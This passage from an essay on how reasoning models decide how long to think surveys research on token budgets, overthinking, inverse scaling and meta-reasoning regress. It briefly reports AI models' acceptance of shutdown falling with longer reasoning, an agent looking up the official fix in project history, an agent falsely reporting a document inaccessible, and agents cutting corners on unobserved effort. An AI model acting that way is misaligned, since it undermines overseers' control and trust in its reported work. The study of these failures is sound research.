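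The strict rule may understate how well the models would do in practice. A model gets no credit for a problem that originally took 3,000 tokens if its plan assigns 2,900, even though it might have solved the problem within that limit by working more concisely. The random order used for comparison also requires no token assignments, so a negative score does not mean the models planned worse than a random planner would under the same rule.

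Another comparison gives better evidence that the models assigned tokens badly. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's problems and their order but divided the budget equally among them. This closed 57 percent of the gap between the strict and lenient scores. Giving each problem 20 percent more tokens than it had used before closed 89 percent. The models' own assignments were therefore worse than equal shares, as they were on the longest exams in Fan and colleagues' study.

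Extended reasoning generally made the models better at solving problems but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them recognize unanswerable questions. In a separate test of ten models, the share of such questions they left out of their plans rose from 26 percent without extended reasoning to 47 percent with it.

Neither study included the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it is still unknown how well a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra would divide a budget. The results so far suggest that skill at solving problems is not enough to do this well.

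### Training a model to skip questions

Models can learn to divide a budget better. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to predict, before starting a problem, how many tokens it would take. The model labels each problem as needing fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or as one to skip. The researchers first taught it these labels with examples. They marked problems it repeatedly failed as ones to skip.

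They then trained it by reinforcement learning on exams of three mathematics problems with a shared budget of 1,024 tokens. It earned a point for a problem only if its answer was correct and its prediction matched the number of tokens it used. For comparison, they trained another version to answer correctly within the budget without making predictions. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of three. In the hard order, the more difficult problems come earlier.

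| Version of the model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Hard order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard order, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Trained without predictions | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Trained with predictions | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement came from practice at working within a budget, with or without predictions. The version without predictions did slightly better with 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, but the version with predictions did better with half that, especially when the hard problems came first. Perhaps the model learned habits that suited 1,024 tokens from practice alone, while learning to estimate how many tokens a problem would take also helped it when it had fewer to use.

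With 512 tokens and the hard order, the trained model also did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, a 685-billion-parameter model that averaged 0.49 correct answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no special training for these exams, and 512 tokens is very little for three problems, so the result reflects practice with tight budgets more than general ability.

### A stopping rule learned in training

Training avoids the regress of thinking about how long to think by settling in advance how the model will decide when to stop. Researchers choose the rewards, penalties and caps, and training adjusts the model until it tends to reason for a suitable length. When the model later answers a question, it continues or stops according to these learned tendencies, without calculating the value of the next token.

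Following the learned rule therefore takes almost no extra computation. Kassenaar and colleagues' model uses one token to choose a mode, and Zhai and colleagues report that their router uses less than 1 percent of the computation needed to answer. Training takes far more, but a company can spread that computation over every later request, as a designer can with the search for a good program.

But these systems don't check, while working, whether the rule suits the question. De Sabbata and colleagues could reward useful reasoning in training because they knew the correct answers. A model in use has no correct answer to compare against, so it can't calculate the same reward. If it stops too early and gives a wrong answer, it may have no way to detect the error.

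The risk is greatest when new questions differ from the training questions. De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on a broad set of unfamiliar multiple-choice questions. The larger model used 28 percent fewer tokens than the STaR version, but its accuracy was 36.4 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for the STaR version. The margins of error overlap, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but the model may also have learned to be brief on questions that needed more thought.

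A developer could add a second model to judge whether the first had reasoned enough. The second model would also use computation and need its own rule for how long to spend judging. In Conlisk's terms, this moves the developer from F(P) to F²(P). The second model might still be worthwhile for expensive decisions, just as checking the delivery van's route was when the check cost less than it saved.

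Without such a check, the model can still be rational by Weatherson's standard, because it follows a good rule and does so not by accident but because training selected the rule for its results. But those results are averages over many questions. An effort sweep also measures averages, so a developer may find that medium effort gives the best results on 1,000 test requests without learning which of the next day's requests will need more.

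## When more thinking makes a decision worse

In practice, more thinking can lead to a worse decision, even when it uses no resources. The stopping rules described so far are based on the assumption that another step of thinking can only improve a decision or leave it the same, so an agent's only reason to stop is to save resources.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it acts. Let P(e) be the probability that the evidence turns out to be e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a in that case. An agent that doesn't look must take the same action whatever e is, while an agent that looks can take the best action for each result. Therefore

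Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) EU(a | e),

where each maximum is over the available actions. The two sides are equal if one action is best whatever the evidence shows. In the earlier choice between A, worth 10, and B, worth either 20 or 2, the left side is 13 and the right side is 10.

The theorem does not always apply to thinking, even though a step of thinking resembles an experiment. Its proof assumes that the agent revises its probabilities correctly after each result, that the evidence is real and free, that the payoffs stay the same while the agent examines the evidence, and that nobody else's behavior depends on whether the agent looks. A bounded agent can break any of these conditions. It may reason badly, imagine a test's result instead of running the test, take so long that circumstances change, or face someone who has predicted how it will reason.

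### Errors in long reasoning

A long argument has more steps that could be wrong than a short one. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and one error makes the conclusion wrong, a 10-step argument succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a 100-step argument about 37 percent. Longer reasoning can also catch mistakes, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested three Claude models, three OpenAI o-series models, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ 32B. In some trials they assigned each model a reasoning budget. In others they set no budget and sorted five responses to each question by length.

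The simplest task described two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements or computer code, and asked how many objects there were. The answer was always two. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100 percent of the time with little or no reasoning, but 85 to 90 percent with more. With five distractors and no assigned reasoning budget, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest responses to 30 percent for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy improved with a larger budget when the distractor was code.

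In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, longer responses were less accurate when the models chose their own length, but results were mixed when they were assigned a budget. Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being shut down. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3.

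Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The results from responses sorted by length are weaker evidence than those from assigned budgets, because a model that gets confused early may write a long response and then give a wrong answer, in which case the length did not cause the error. DeepSeek R1's steep fall in accuracy appeared only in the sorted responses. The same weakness applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also sorted responses and found that, with distractors in the prompt, longer ones were less accurate on every benchmark and model tested.

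### How often models abandon a correct answer

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) identifies another reason why long reasoning can look harmful. Researchers often plot accuracy among the responses that are still unfinished after a given number of tokens. Suppose a model is working on ten problems and has the right answer to eight. It then finishes six of those eight. Accuracy among the unfinished problems falls from 80 to 50 percent, even though no answer has changed.

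Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in the answers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished responses fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points among the responses that kept going, but losing the finished responses, which were more often correct, lowered the average by 16.8 points. Whenever accuracy among unfinished responses fell in the other five models they tested, the loss of finished responses was again the cause.

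To measure the harm directly, the researchers also found 379 points in the reasoning at which the smallest model already had a correct answer, and had it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and most of the losses came from a few problems. At 348 of the points, the model kept the right answer all four times. When the researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of these points, the model was right 32 percent of the time if it had to answer immediately and 94 percent of the time if it could keep thinking.

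An ideal rule that knew the correct answers and stopped each response at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smallest model and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion parameters. But *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports large gains from ideal stopping on tests that include images as well as text. Both results may overstate what a real rule could achieve, because an ideal rule gets credit even when a model reaches the right answer by luck. Harm also seems to begin later on harder problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* puts the starting point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

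Zhou and colleagues' models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested larger ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. But they ran each task only once per effort level, and when they checked another benchmark with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as expected by chance.

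In other studies, more effort helped. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.7 from high to extra-high effort increased perfect first attempts at a coding task from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 began to do worse on long chains of deductions at low effort but stayed nearly perfect at medium and high effort. Neither study used distractors like those in Gema and colleagues' counting task, so the results don't conflict. Longer reasoning seems to help on most tasks that need it and to do harm mainly when something in the question misleads the model.

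### Thinking instead of looking

A programmer who doesn't know which of two functions contains a bug can think about the code for an hour or run a test that takes ten seconds. An agent that keeps thinking may reason well from its assumptions and still be wrong, because it never checked them.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in 19 language models fixing real bugs in open-source software. It defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning without seeking or using feedback from the environment. Some agents kept planning without acting. Others issued several commands that depended on one another without waiting for the first result, or ended the task based on a predicted outcome they hadn't checked.

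Another language model read a record of each attempt, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 for appropriate interaction to 10 for complete detachment from feedback. Its scores agreed closely with those of four experts on 20 attempts. Models trained to reason averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower across the reasoning models and about 16 points lower across the others.

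These correlations don't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since a weak model may both ignore feedback and write bad fixes. But the score also helped pick out good attempts by a single model. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0 percent of the bugs at low effort, at a cost of $400. Running it twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3 percent and the cost to $800. One attempt at high effort fixed 29.1 percent and cost $1,400.

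Overthinking in this sense is different from thinking a lot. o1's average overthinking score was slightly higher at low reasoning effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43), so the model relied a little more on unchecked assumptions when it reasoned less.

Later studies found similar failures. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that decided an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents with a fixed token budget gained more from extra interactions than from longer reasoning before each one. Prompts to think longer changed the agent's next action only 15 percent of the time.

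*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) compared effort levels on 600 computer tasks in which reports from other agents conflicted with the evidence. The table shows task completion rates for five of the models tested.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
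| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with more effort. At high effort, it used all 20 permitted steps on 89 percent of the tasks. Lai and colleagues attribute its decline to repetitive thinking that replaced useful actions. The later Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no comparable decline.

In some newer agents, higher effort leads to more searching for information as well as more thinking. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Some of the extra searching was for a ready-made answer. The agent read the official fix in the project's history on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at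 extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent.

Much of an agent's reasoning may also use resources without making its decisions better or worse. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted 41 to 46 percent of the reasoning of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, while it worked, and its results stayed largely the same.

More reasoning can also do no harm but still fail to replace looking. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures that people solve by looking back repeatedly, for example to trace a tangled rope. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent of them at its highest effort level, while three people averaged 96.1 percent.

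### A correct answer to an outdated question

Suppose an agent reads a faulty function in a program and spends ten minutes working out a repair. Meanwhile, a colleague rewrites the function. The agent's repair is correct for the version it read, but applying it now would break the program. More careful reasoning would only have increased the delay.

A fixed penalty per second does not describe this problem well, because the delay can change which action is best. Suppose an agent's chance of having the right answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), as in Horvitz and Breese's formula for quality, and the chance that its question is still current is e^(−ht). If an outdated answer is worth nothing, the agent's chance of success is

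e^(−ht)(1 − e^(−kt)),

which is highest at t = ln(1 + k/h)/k. With k at 0.1 and h at 0.02, the agent should think for about 18 seconds, which gives it a 58 percent chance of success. If it thinks for a minute, its answer is almost certain to be right for the original question, but its chance of success falls to 30 percent.

Waiting for more information before starting to think can also be a mistake. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that receives a sports report in four parts, one per second, starting at time 0. The report ends after 4 seconds, and the system must answer a question about it by 4.5 seconds. It can count only what the question asks about, which is quick, or index everything, which takes more work but prepares it for any question. It can also guess the question and start counting. The table shows when it delivers its answer.

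| Strategy | Question known at the start | Question arrives at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what the question asks about | 4.25 s | 5.25 s |
| Index everything | 4.25 s | 4.25 s |
| Guess the question | Not needed | 4.5 s if right, 5.5 s if wrong |

If the question arrives at the end, only the index guarantees an answer on time. The index takes 3.25 seconds of processing, while counting only what the question asks about takes 1.25. A system limited to 2.75 seconds of processing can't complete the index, so it has to guess.

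Work done in advance can also leave an agent with false assumptions. In another of Zhang's examples, a user tells an interviewing program about using an AI model for customer reports. While the user is still speaking, the program guesses that organizing the data is the hard part. The user then explains that the data is already organized and the AI only adjusts the tone. If the program still asks how much time the AI saved on cleaning data, its question fits the topic but relies on an assumption the user has just contradicted. Deleting the guess from the program's notes may not be enough, because a summary or later reasoning may already depend on it.

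Zhang's paper is a research proposal with no measurements, so it shows how delay can spoil a decision but not how often this happens.

### When others predict the agent's reasoning

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take both a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. Beforehand, a predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

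In this version, the predictor knows the agent's program but has less computing power than the agent. One might expect the extra power to help the agent, but it can do the opposite:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted, and so whether the closed box is full.
2. The agent now treats the prediction as a fixed fact. Whether the closed box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
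3. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever the simulation shows.
4. The predictor can work this out from the agent's program without running the whole simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, while a simpler agent programmed to always take only the closed box gets $1 million. Even if the simulation used almost no resources, being the kind of agent that acts on it leaves the agent with $999,000 less. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the probability that the box is full depends on how the agent would use the information.

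The more powerful agent can also get the million if, before simulating the predictor, it commits to taking only the closed box whatever it later learns. The predictor fills the box if it can recognize this commitment. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box yields p × $1 million on average, and taking both yields (1 − p) × $1 million + $1,000. Taking one box is better on average if p is above 0.5005.

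An agent following updateless decision theory makes this kind of commitment for every choice. It chooses a complete policy based on what it believed before learning anything, then does what the policy prescribes for the facts it observes. Logical updatelessness extends this to facts the agent learns by computing, such as the result of a simulation.

The forum discussion *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* begins with the objection that updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't specify how long an agent should think before acting. Finding the best complete policy would take infinite computation, so a real agent has to start acting before it has finished. The questioner suggests that such agents might gradually approach the behavior UDT recommends, or might do better by updating on evidence as usual.

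A reply argues that the conflict is smaller than it appears. An agent that has thought only briefly can still choose a policy that affects what others predict, while one that has already worked out their predictions may see them as fixed. This disadvantage, like delay, seems to count against thinking longer. But the reply also gives a reason not to count it, because on its view the agent loses by choosing its policy too late, not by thinking too much. The agent should therefore still think for as long as its resources allow, but decide early how it will use its conclusions.

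The second view fits the example better, because an agent committed to taking one box can run the simulation without losing anything. But committing early also has risks. In another example from the discussion, two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each is tempted to exploit the other. One player can commit to predicting the other's choice and copying it, which gives the other a reason to cooperate. The player has to think long enough to find this strategy, but stop before working out what the other will do. According to the reply, it is far from clear how an agent should make this trade-off, and the reply's solution to Agent Simulates Predictor is speculative.

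Some philosophers would also deny that taking one box is rational. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. These philosophers can accept that agents who take one box end up richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrational behavior.

### Changing the value-of-computation rule

Russell and Wefald's formula credits a computation with the expected utility of the action that looks best afterward. If the reasoning is faulty, an agent can talk itself into a bad action and still count a large gain. The formula should instead use the actual expected utility of the action the agent would choose, even if the agent misjudges it. For a model answering a question, Zhou and colleagues write the value of continuing as

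chance that the final answer is right − chance that the current answer is right − price of the extra tokens.

More thinking can make an answer worse even when tokens are free. To decide when to stop, a model needs to compare the chance that its current answer is right with the chance that its final answer will be. If the final answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, the model should stop if its current answer has a 75 percent chance and continue if it has a 25 percent chance. Both chances are difficult to estimate in practice. None of the 44 practical stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues tried on their smallest model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Where a reliable test of the answer exists, a simpler method is to start at the lowest effort and raise it only if the answer fails the test. Sun and colleagues found that this solved at least as many tasks as always using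 the highest effort.

An agent that can gather new information should compare thinking with that option, as well as with stopping. Suppose a working repair is worth $10, and the agent is 60 percent sure which of two repairs works. Another minute of thought costs 20 cents and would raise its chance of choosing correctly to 65 percent, for a net gain of 30 cents. A test costs 50 cents and would identify the right repair, for a net gain of $3.50. An agent that compared thinking only with stopping would keep thinking, but it should run the test because the net gain is larger.

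If the world may change while the agent thinks, the agent should value each action as of the time it would act. The value of thinking for ten minutes is then the expected utility of the action it would take ten minutes from now, minus both the expected utility of acting now and the utility of the resources the computation would use. The agent should also consider checking the situation again just before acting. In the software example, a quick look at the function would have shown that the repair was out of date.

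No adjustment to the penalty for each computation is enough when others can predict the agent's reasoning. Once the box is full or empty, the simulation can't change its contents, so a calculation made at that point shows no loss from running it. The agent or its designer has to compare whole policies in advance, including how each policy affects what others do. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality already takes this approach, because it evaluates a complete program by its average results.

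## The argument that the regress makes agents misaligned or unpredictable

An AI agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its designers or users want, and unpredictable if they can't tell in advance what it will do. One can argue that the regress leads to both:

1. Every agent with finite resources relies on a top-level procedure that it has not evaluated.
2. That procedure affects how long the agent thinks, and therefore what it does.
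3. The agent's designers neither chose the procedure nor understand it.
4. The agent's behavior can therefore depart from what its designers intend or expect.

The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true of the same agent. A chess program with a 30-second limit has never evaluated the limit, and the limit affects its moves, but its designer chose the limit and understands it.

### The agent that never acts

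A parable from online discussions of AI alignment supports the first premise. An agent uses much of its computing power on one slow calculation. It diverts some of that power to look for a faster method, soon finds one, and makes better decisions from then on. It then sets up a procedure for deciding when to look for better methods, and finds a way to improve that procedure too. After several more rounds, it is working on procedures for improving procedures for improving procedures and hasn't moved for a long time, and a fast, stupid predator eats it.

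The parable's author divides what an agent relies on into an interior, which the agent has compared with alternatives, and a boundary, which it has not. If a business reviews its projects and also reviews how it reviews them, its boundary is the method it uses for the second review. An agent that tries to justify how it spent its time can give no further reasons once it reaches the boundary. The boundary is also the part the agent has examined least, so it may well be the worst part.

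The agent in the parable has two of the problems that the regress creates. It never gets to act, and it can't fully justify how it spends its time. A time limit would have solved only the first problem.

### Foundations and fast rules

One reply to the parable divides the boundary into floors and ceilings. Floors are foundations, such as mathematical axioms or the rules of probability. Ceilings are fast heuristics that determine an agent's next inference when it doesn't stop to consider what to think about. In the Go program AlphaGo, according to this reply, the floor is the model of the game, which lets the program search through possible moves, and the ceiling is the neural networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions. AlphaGo can safely adjust these networks gradually, using the results of its searches, but a change to its model of the game could upset everything it has learned.

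An agent that questions its floors runs into paradoxes of self-reference. The problem with ceilings is limited computation, since no agent has time to find perfect heuristics. The regress of thinking about thinking therefore mainly concerns ceilings.

Another participant objected that AlphaGo's evaluations of positions are base-level work, and that its highest level is actually the fixed rule for updating its networks. This seems right as far as the regress is concerned, because AlphaGo never compares that rule with alternatives.

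### Logical induction

The reply also proposed logical induction as a ceiling that would need no further level above it. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. A program sets the prices and revises them every day. It satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited loss.

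Suppose the program kept pricing the statement "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for later and later digits. A trader could sell one share in each statement, collecting 30 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share and no limit on the total. The criterion rules this out, so the price must settle near 10 cents unless some efficient method can predict the digits. Savage's bettor was reasoning well by this standard in giving each digit a one-in-ten chance.

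Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of efficient trading strategies into one large trader, then sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Any efficient way to profit from an unreliable heuristic is a trading strategy, so the list eventually includes it. A separate level for checking heuristics would add nothing, much as another level would at Lipman's fixed point.

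But logical induction does not tell an agent when to stop thinking, and by the reply's own account, an agent using it would be the one the predator eats. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't "think about what to think about". They also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of it. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given statement is provable, which logicians have shown to be impossible in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need.

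*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a similar approach to choices. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which pairs an option with a predicted reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of its predictions. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 0.6 and a payment of 0 or 1, equal to a remote binary digit of π. It learns to take the 0.6, but it may choose badly for a long time first. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computation on any given problem "cannot exist".

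The parable's author answered that a theory of good ceilings has to be practical from the start, because an agent can't use a correct theory that is too slow to apply. If an agent uses a heuristic once a second and needs ten seconds to work out whether each use was justified, an hour of use creates ten hours of checking.

This backlog builds up only if the agent has to justify each use separately. It could instead check one use in a hundred, which would take about a tenth of its time, and keep the heuristic if the sample looked good. The agent would then rely on an unexamined choice of sample size, but it would have evidence that the heuristic worked. Data scientists accept a similar compromise when they tune a learning program with an optimizer that has its own settings. If each level has to try ten versions of the level below, three levels require 1,000 trials, and the gains usually shrink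 from one level to the next, though nobody has proved that they always do.

### Judging an AI from outside

The parable's author also drew a conclusion about human oversight. If people can assess an AI in some way, an AI at least as capable as they are should be able to assess itself in the same way. So if the AI can't show that its top-level procedure is sound, people can't either. This would threaten the study of embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, as all real agents are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this subject with theories in which the agent stands outside its environment and is larger than it.

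The claim leaves out advantages that have nothing to do with intelligence. Designers can test a program without meeting its deadlines. An outsider can also know things that an agent cannot know while it is choosing. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, one option gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. An agent that predicted it would take the certain 0.5 would prefer the other option, which would make its prediction wrong. Someone else could run the program and see which option it chose.

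The AI could also run a copy of itself, so the claim may still hold if the AI has the same time and records as its human assessors. But then it is no obstacle to oversight, because people can test whether a program gives good results without proving that its outermost rule is the best possible one.

### Agents that edit their own methods

Some researchers have tried to shrink the boundary by letting agents rewrite the methods they use to improve themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, observe that adding a system to improve the improver only moves the problem up a level. They instead combine the part that performs tasks and the part that makes changes in one program that can edit both. They let this program improve itself at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then gave it the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50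 rounds, the evolved program typically produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the original program's graders typically scored 0. Almost all of the advantage came from the part that makes changes.

Work on higher levels can therefore be worthwhile, despite what happened to the agent in the parable. But the program could not retrain the language model it relied on, and in the main experiments the researchers fixed the rules for scoring new versions and for choosing which ones to develop further.

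The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would go further. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains, it could rewrite even its own proof searcher once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Its proofs would still depend on the axioms it started with. The first premise therefore needs a small correction, since an agent may be able to evaluate any part of itself, even though each evaluation relies on some rule that the agent is not evaluating at that moment.

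A rule that an agent has never examined may still have been tested by selection. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains fast inner rules that may be misguided. For example, a firm may never have examined its pricing method, but firms with very bad methods tend to close. This is less reassuring for a new AI system, which may be the first of its kind, with no earlier versions for selection to have acted on. Selection also favors whatever survives, which may not be what the designers wanted.

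The essay *Learning Normativity* raises a more serious concern, which applies whether or not an agent can justify itself. Suppose people want to correct how a system reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves. They could add a level that receives these corrections and adjusts the levels below it, but that level would not be open to the same kind of correction and "may therefore be malign". A follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, points out that adding another level to oversee the rest would leave the new level without oversight. The proposed remedy is a single learner that accepts corrections to every part of its reasoning, including how it interprets corrections. People would need tools that show them how the system reasons. The system would also have to interpret corrections in good faith from the start, because otherwise it could twist them.

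This concern applies mainly to top-level procedures that a system has learned. If a chess program's time limit is too short, someone can increase it.

### Who chose the stopping rule

The second premise is true only when a different amount of thinking would lead to a different choice. If a driver would take the same highway after five seconds of thought or fifty, the rule for when to stop thinking doesn't affect the choice. For language models working on hard problems, the amount of reasoning often does affect the answer.

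Whether designers chose the rule and understand it depends on its type. If they set a fixed budget, such as 30 seconds or 10,000 tokens, they know exactly when the program must stop but may not know what answer it will have reached.

*ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a stopping rule that people designed for a language model. After each sentence of reasoning, the rule compares the probabilities of the model's most likely next token and the token that ends the reasoning. If the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is small enough, the rule ends the reasoning. With a threshold of 0.7, this happens once the most likely token is no more than about twice as probable as the stopping token. The designers can explain the rule in a sentence, but they have to run the model to find out when it will stop, because the probabilities come from training.

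Designers choose the rewards used to train a learned rule but not the rule itself, so the results can surprise them. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes "length collapse", in which a model's reasoning shrinks drastically during training while its reward keeps rising. Penalizing length only when the answer is correct can make training more stable, but *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the reason for this as an open question.

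Even so, researchers can partly read learned rules. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple formula could predict how many tokens one model would use to reason about a mathematics problem, using only the model's internal activity after it had read the problem and before it began to reason. The correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84. The paper also identifies a pattern of activity that was stronger for harder problems. Adding this pattern made the open models tested reason for longer, while subtracting it made them stop sooner and generally lowered their accuracy.

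The length of a model's reasoning can be predictable but poorly matched to the problem. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that length was only loosely related to difficulty in small models trained from scratch to reproduce the steps of a search algorithm. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues describe a model that reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then continued for another 452.

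Huang and colleagues attribute much of this excess to how models generate text. A model may assign a high probability to a short line of reasoning as a whole but a low probability to the token that ends it, so choosing one token at a time tends to miss the early ending. On 100 mathematics problems, searching for the most probable lines of reasoning raised accuracy from 84 to 92 percent and cut the average reasoning from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. A model's stopping point therefore depends partly on a generation method that its designers chose and can change.

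The third premise is thus false for fixed budgets and only partly true for designed rules. It is most nearly true for learned rules, but designers choose the rewards and can predict much of the resulting behavior.

### Three explanations for erratic behavior

The chess program, a model using ThinkBrake and a model with a learned rule all rely on top-level procedures they have not evaluated. Yet anyone can predict when the chess program will move. Predictable and unpredictable agents both have unevaluated procedures, so having one doesn't make an agent unpredictable.

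A program with a limit on its running time never enters an infinite regress. The regress can explain why no agent can completely justify its way of thinking from within, and why adding more levels of review never completes the justification. It might also explain some wasted effort, if a program uses many of its tokens reconsidering whether to continue. It doesn't explain why an agent makes one mistake rather than another.

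Unpredictable behavior could instead come from cutting deliberation short. Suppose a firm's program alternates between $10 and $12 as its estimate of the best price, and charges the current estimate when time runs out. If the limit is in seconds, the price may depend on how busy the processor is. The program would then be erratic even if the designer had an excellent reason for the limit. Limiting the number of calculations instead would make the price the same every time, though not necessarily right.

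Unexpected behavior can also come from training, because nobody can inspect what a model has learned. For example, a model may have learned, without its designers knowing, to trust any document with an official-looking title. It would then act in ways they did not expect, even if it had plenty of time to think and used a rule they fully understood to decide when to stop.

### Checks that nobody rewards

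Because deliberation uses resources, an agent can become misaligned even without the regress. Economists call it moral hazard when one party works for another who can't observe how much effort the work takes. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) explains that cutting corners is then rational for the worker.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply this idea to AI agents. An agent uses x tokens, which the user cannot see, and receives a share α of the value of the result. Quality follows the curve that Horvitz and Breese used, except that it approaches a ceiling M instead of 1. If each token costs c, the agent's payoff is

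αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx,

which is highest at

x* = ln(αMk/c)/k.

Halving the agent's share therefore has the same effect as doubling the cost of thinking. In Horvitz and Breese's example, that doubling cut the best thinking time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23. With that example's original figures, the user does best by offering the agent about 63 percent of the benefit. The agent then thinks for 4.6 seconds and reaches a quality of 0.37, compared with 0.60 if it received the whole benefit.

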